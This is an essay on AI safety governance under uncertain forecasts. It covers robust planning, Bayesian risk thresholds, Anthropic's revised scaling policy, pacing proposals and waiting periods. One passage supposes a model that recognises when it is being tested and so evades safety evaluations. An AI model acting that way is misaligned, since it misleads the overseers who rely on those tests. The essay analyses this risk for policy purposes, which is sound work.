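A sensible framework would use default safeguards for dangers that staff can already describe and a tested procedure for halting for those they can't. Forecasts, including the dates that companies must give the EU's AI Office, would then mainly help staff decide what to build next. A forecast that was off by several months would waste some effort but wouldn't leave the public unprotected.

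### Planning when nobody agrees on the odds

Planners in other fields have long had to make expensive decisions without a reliable forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, a research organisation, set out a method for making such decisions in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call uncertainty "deep" when people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results, how likely the results are, or how much each result matters.

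The method starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan by computer in a very large number of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then change it. They compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best available plan would in the same future. A plan with little regret in most futures is robust, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

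Starting the nine-month safeguard now rather than in month 5 means five fewer months without protection if models arrive in month 7, but five more months with an idle safeguard if they arrive in month 14 or 28. If the three dates are equally likely, starting now is better as long as an unprotected month is more than twice as bad as an idle one. For a safeguard against biological weapons, most people would think an unprotected month is far worse than that, so they could agree to start now even if they disagree about the odds.

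Plans for deep uncertainty also tend to include signposts, which are measurements that planners use to decide when to move to the next step. Under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences, officials monitor sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward a decision on a new barrier if the water rises faster than expected. In timing that decision, they allow for the many years a barrier takes to build.

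Signposts are less reliable for AI than for sea level, which rises slowly and which gauges measure directly. By contrast, OpenAI went from a model that never broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network to one that always did. A company that relies on signposts therefore also needs protection in case one fails.

### Thresholds based on probability

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests stating probabilities explicitly. It reviewed companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and found that most treat a model as risky above a certain level and safe below it, without giving probabilities. Many also use words such as "meaningful" without defining them. A few include numbers. Magic, an AI coding company, set its threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's first framework proposed a more than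 twofold saving in an attacker's time, a figure OpenAI later removed.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks. Each node in the network represents an uncertain fact, with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which facts affect others. When new evidence changes one node, a computer updates the rest.

A very small network has two nodes: whether a model is dangerous, and whether a safety test flags it. Suppose experts give a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and the test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones. If the test flags this model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 43 percent. If the test doesn't flag it, the chance falls to about 3 percent.

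Now suppose staff learn that the model may recognise when it is being tested, and they think the test would flag only 60 percent of dangerous models. A clean result then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to 12.5 percent. If the company has agreed to add safeguards whenever that chance is above 10 percent, it must add them because of its doubts about the test. Under an ordinary yes-or-no threshold, the model would have passed with the same result.

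Jackson and colleagues use the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Their nodes would include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well AI selects targets, how much of an attack it automates and how many attacks take place. Useful data exist for some of these nodes. In one experiment they cite, 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in automated AI messages, the same rate as for messages from human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Other nodes are harder to estimate. The number of phishing attacks observed per quarter roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, but AI is only one possible cause.

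The proposal shows how to choose the nodes but does not fill in a complete network or set a threshold. The researchers acknowledge that they have no objective data to check whether such a network is right about intolerable risks, that experts often disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Someone also has to keep the network up to date. Even then, people would have to decide how much risk to accept.

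A network can also produce a wrong estimate with high confidence if its designers leave out a route to harm. It would be safer to build several versions, using estimates from experts who disagree, and to start with the safeguards that every version justifies. This would keep the probabilities visible without making the whole plan depend on one set of them.

### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

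Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied a pause if the safeguards were late. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0. It worried that careless competitors would set the pace, and argued that a company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

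Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had earlier written the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, thinks nobody yet knows enough to write rigid rules that will still look wise when they take effect, and that a bad rule could force a company into a very expensive pause for little gain in safety. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and cites the work on blocking dangerous biology requests as a success for that approach. He also thinks a pause by one company could sometimes be right, but that the circumstances are too hard to specify in advance.

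Karnofsky's argument is most convincing for safeguards that take years to build, such as security that could stop the best-resourced governments from stealing a model. If this security takes three years to build and the median forecast puts the dangerous model 14 months away, the company has a 91 percent chance of being late and would have to pause for 21 months on average. No company seems likely to do this while its competitors carry on.

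The old policy could also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund explain in their analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so would trigger a costly pause.

They also point out that the old promise always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore started from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker protections and promises stronger ones only if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead.

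Williams and Freund see three ways Anthropic could have dealt with late safeguards. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and added other measures, which they think was the best choice.

Williams and Freund still have serious concerns. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends a release would attract much less attention. Other companies may copy the weaker promises and leave out the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.

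Anthropic included a narrower version of the second idea. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors already pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors'.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part commentary from April 2026, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises. He agrees that announcing the change was better than quietly ignoring the old policy later, and he doesn't want Anthropic to pause merely because it once said it would. He objects that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support or work for the company, and that Anthropic benefited from their trust.

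There is good evidence that Anthropic employees presented the promise to pause as firm. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear, and quoted the policy: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger replies that he was only describing what the conditions were, and never claimed that they couldn't change.

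Habryka thinks the old policy is unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants to hold the company responsible for having made the promise. That seems fair, because if companies can drop a promise without consequences whenever it becomes hard to keep, nobody can rely on their other promises either.

In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz notes that nothing in the new policy automatically blocks a release, and that Anthropic judges whether its own arguments for safety are strong enough. He also worries that the company will lose the practical ability to pause, and argues that it should firmly commit to keeping that ability.

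Under this last proposal, Anthropic could have promised to test its ability to halt, and to pause for up to three months if a safeguard was late. It would not have had to stop alone for years. A three-month pause would cover the average shortfall for the nine-month safeguard if work starts now, but it would do little for the three-year safeguard, which probably needs rules that also apply to competitors.

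### Can such commitments survive competition?

The least demanding commitments are the most likely to survive competition. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it kept its existing safeguards against biological misuse and added more reporting. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs about the same, but did not promise to delay a model to do so. It dropped its commitment to an open-ended pause, which offered the most protection if a dangerous model arrived early.

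Yet companies did slow down later in 2026, even though no rule clearly forced them to. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that capabilities had to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. OpenAI's 11-day training pause began the same month.

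On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if its safety work isn't far enough along. It was not a response to an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 people moved to safety work and that Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

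Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The six-week delay probably doesn't meet that condition, because research continued and only one stage of training had to wait. But it does show that a leading company can accept a delay of weeks without a binding rule, even in the month it sold shares to the public. A delay of 21 months would be much harder to accept.

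Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A limit on intelligence is a measured threshold, so people would first have to agree on how to measure intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down unilaterally puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

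A law could remove much of that disadvantage by applying the same rule to every domestic competitor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and government power to pace development. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

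Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, but both think liability is not enough by itself. Liability doesn't require anyone to predict when a model will become dangerous, and it applies to competitors too. But it compensates people only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company is worth.

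### A waiting period between models

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could later lengthen the period. Applying the limit would require deciding whether a new model is significantly better than the last one, but not predicting when AI will be able to build its successors without human help.

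Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During that time, it won't use a new frontier model for research on improving later models, and it may lengthen the period. As worded, the promise doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model during those two weeks, so a competitor could in principle use it for AI research before Anthropic does. A law would also have to cover that case.

Critics have tried to estimate how much time the waits would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will arrive.

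| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |
| Wait of 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |

By comparison, Lifland estimates the six-week delay in pre-training will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat understates the effect. The delay affects one training run while research on better methods continues. His estimates for the waiting periods are medians from wide ranges, and they assume the company waits before every small improvement. Waiting only before major releases would presumably gain less time.

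Even the longer waits gain only months because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal, in its current form, would not gain that much time. If the gain grows in proportion to the wait, then at the ratio they found for a 60-day wait, gaining a full year would take a wait of almost six months.

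In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He compares AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver has to stop because slowing down a little doesn't help. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI can improve itself, so the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

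A short wait can still meaningfully reduce the chance that a company already building a safeguard finishes it late. If a 60 to 90 day rule delayed the dangerous model by two months in every scenario, the company with the nine-month safeguard would have a 16 percent chance of being late instead of 26 percent. The two-week delay in Anthropic's version would lower the chance only to 24 percent. The longer wait would also give testers time for experiments that take several weeks, while 14 days mainly allows quick tests.

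Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and he thinks Anthropic's experiment is useful practice. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models at particular capability levels, because risk assessment isn't yet good enough to settle disputes about which models are too dangerous. A limit on computing power would also depend less on forecasts, since officials can count chips more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is.

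The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. It thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei is more hopeful that careful companies can make the risk very small, and sees trade restrictions as one way to slow competitors in China. Much of their disagreement is about another forecast, how long safety research will take. A law that let an agency lengthen the waiting period would be useful to both sides, because officials could start with 60 days and extend it if safety research fell behind.

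### Scoring a plan with target dates

The goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap have target dates, though the company says they are not "hard commitments". Mowshowitz lists these examples from the first Roadmap, published with version 3.0 in February 2026.

| Target date | Goal |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | A roadmap for policymakers |
| October 1, 2026 | Assessments of how well Claude follows its constitution, the document that describes how it should behave |
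| January 1, 2027 | World-class internal red-teaming (attempts to defeat the company's own safeguards), and automated investigation of attacks |
| January 1, 2027 | "Moving towards" complete records of important AI development work |
| July 1, 2027 | Security improvements across the company |

The Roadmap is easier to check than a private forecast because anyone can compare its dates with what Anthropic later reports. Anthropic keeps old versions online, must report missed goals in its Risk Reports, and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. But Anthropic itself judges whether it met its goals, and the outside compliance review it commissions about once a year covers procedures, not results.

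Some goals are too vague to score. A company can nearly always say that it is "moving towards" something, and people can disagree about what counts as world-class. The policy's goal for red-teaming is better because an independent judge could check it. Under that goal, Anthropic's staff should be better at finding possible ways around its safeguards than all the outside researchers in its reward programmes combined.

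A fixed schedule can also fail when a threshold is met early. Anthropic had expected that AI might automate research as soon as early 2027, and it planned to finish most of its goals by then. On November 10, 2026, it announced that it had met its AI research threshold, nearly two months before the January goals were due and almost eight months before the July goal. It may still have some time, because it judged the threshold met based on an expectation of faster progress. But even if the forecast of early 2027 had been accurate, the July security improvements would have come too late.

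Anthropic could make the Roadmap more informative by giving each goal a probability of being finished on time. Outsiders could then calculate Brier scores for the company's plans. Once enough goals were finished, they would also know how long its safeguards take, which matters as much to the lead-time calculation as the arrival date does. If projects usually take 50 percent longer than planned, the nine-month safeguard takes 13.5 months, and a company that starts today with a 14-month forecast has a 48 percent chance of being late instead of 26 percent.
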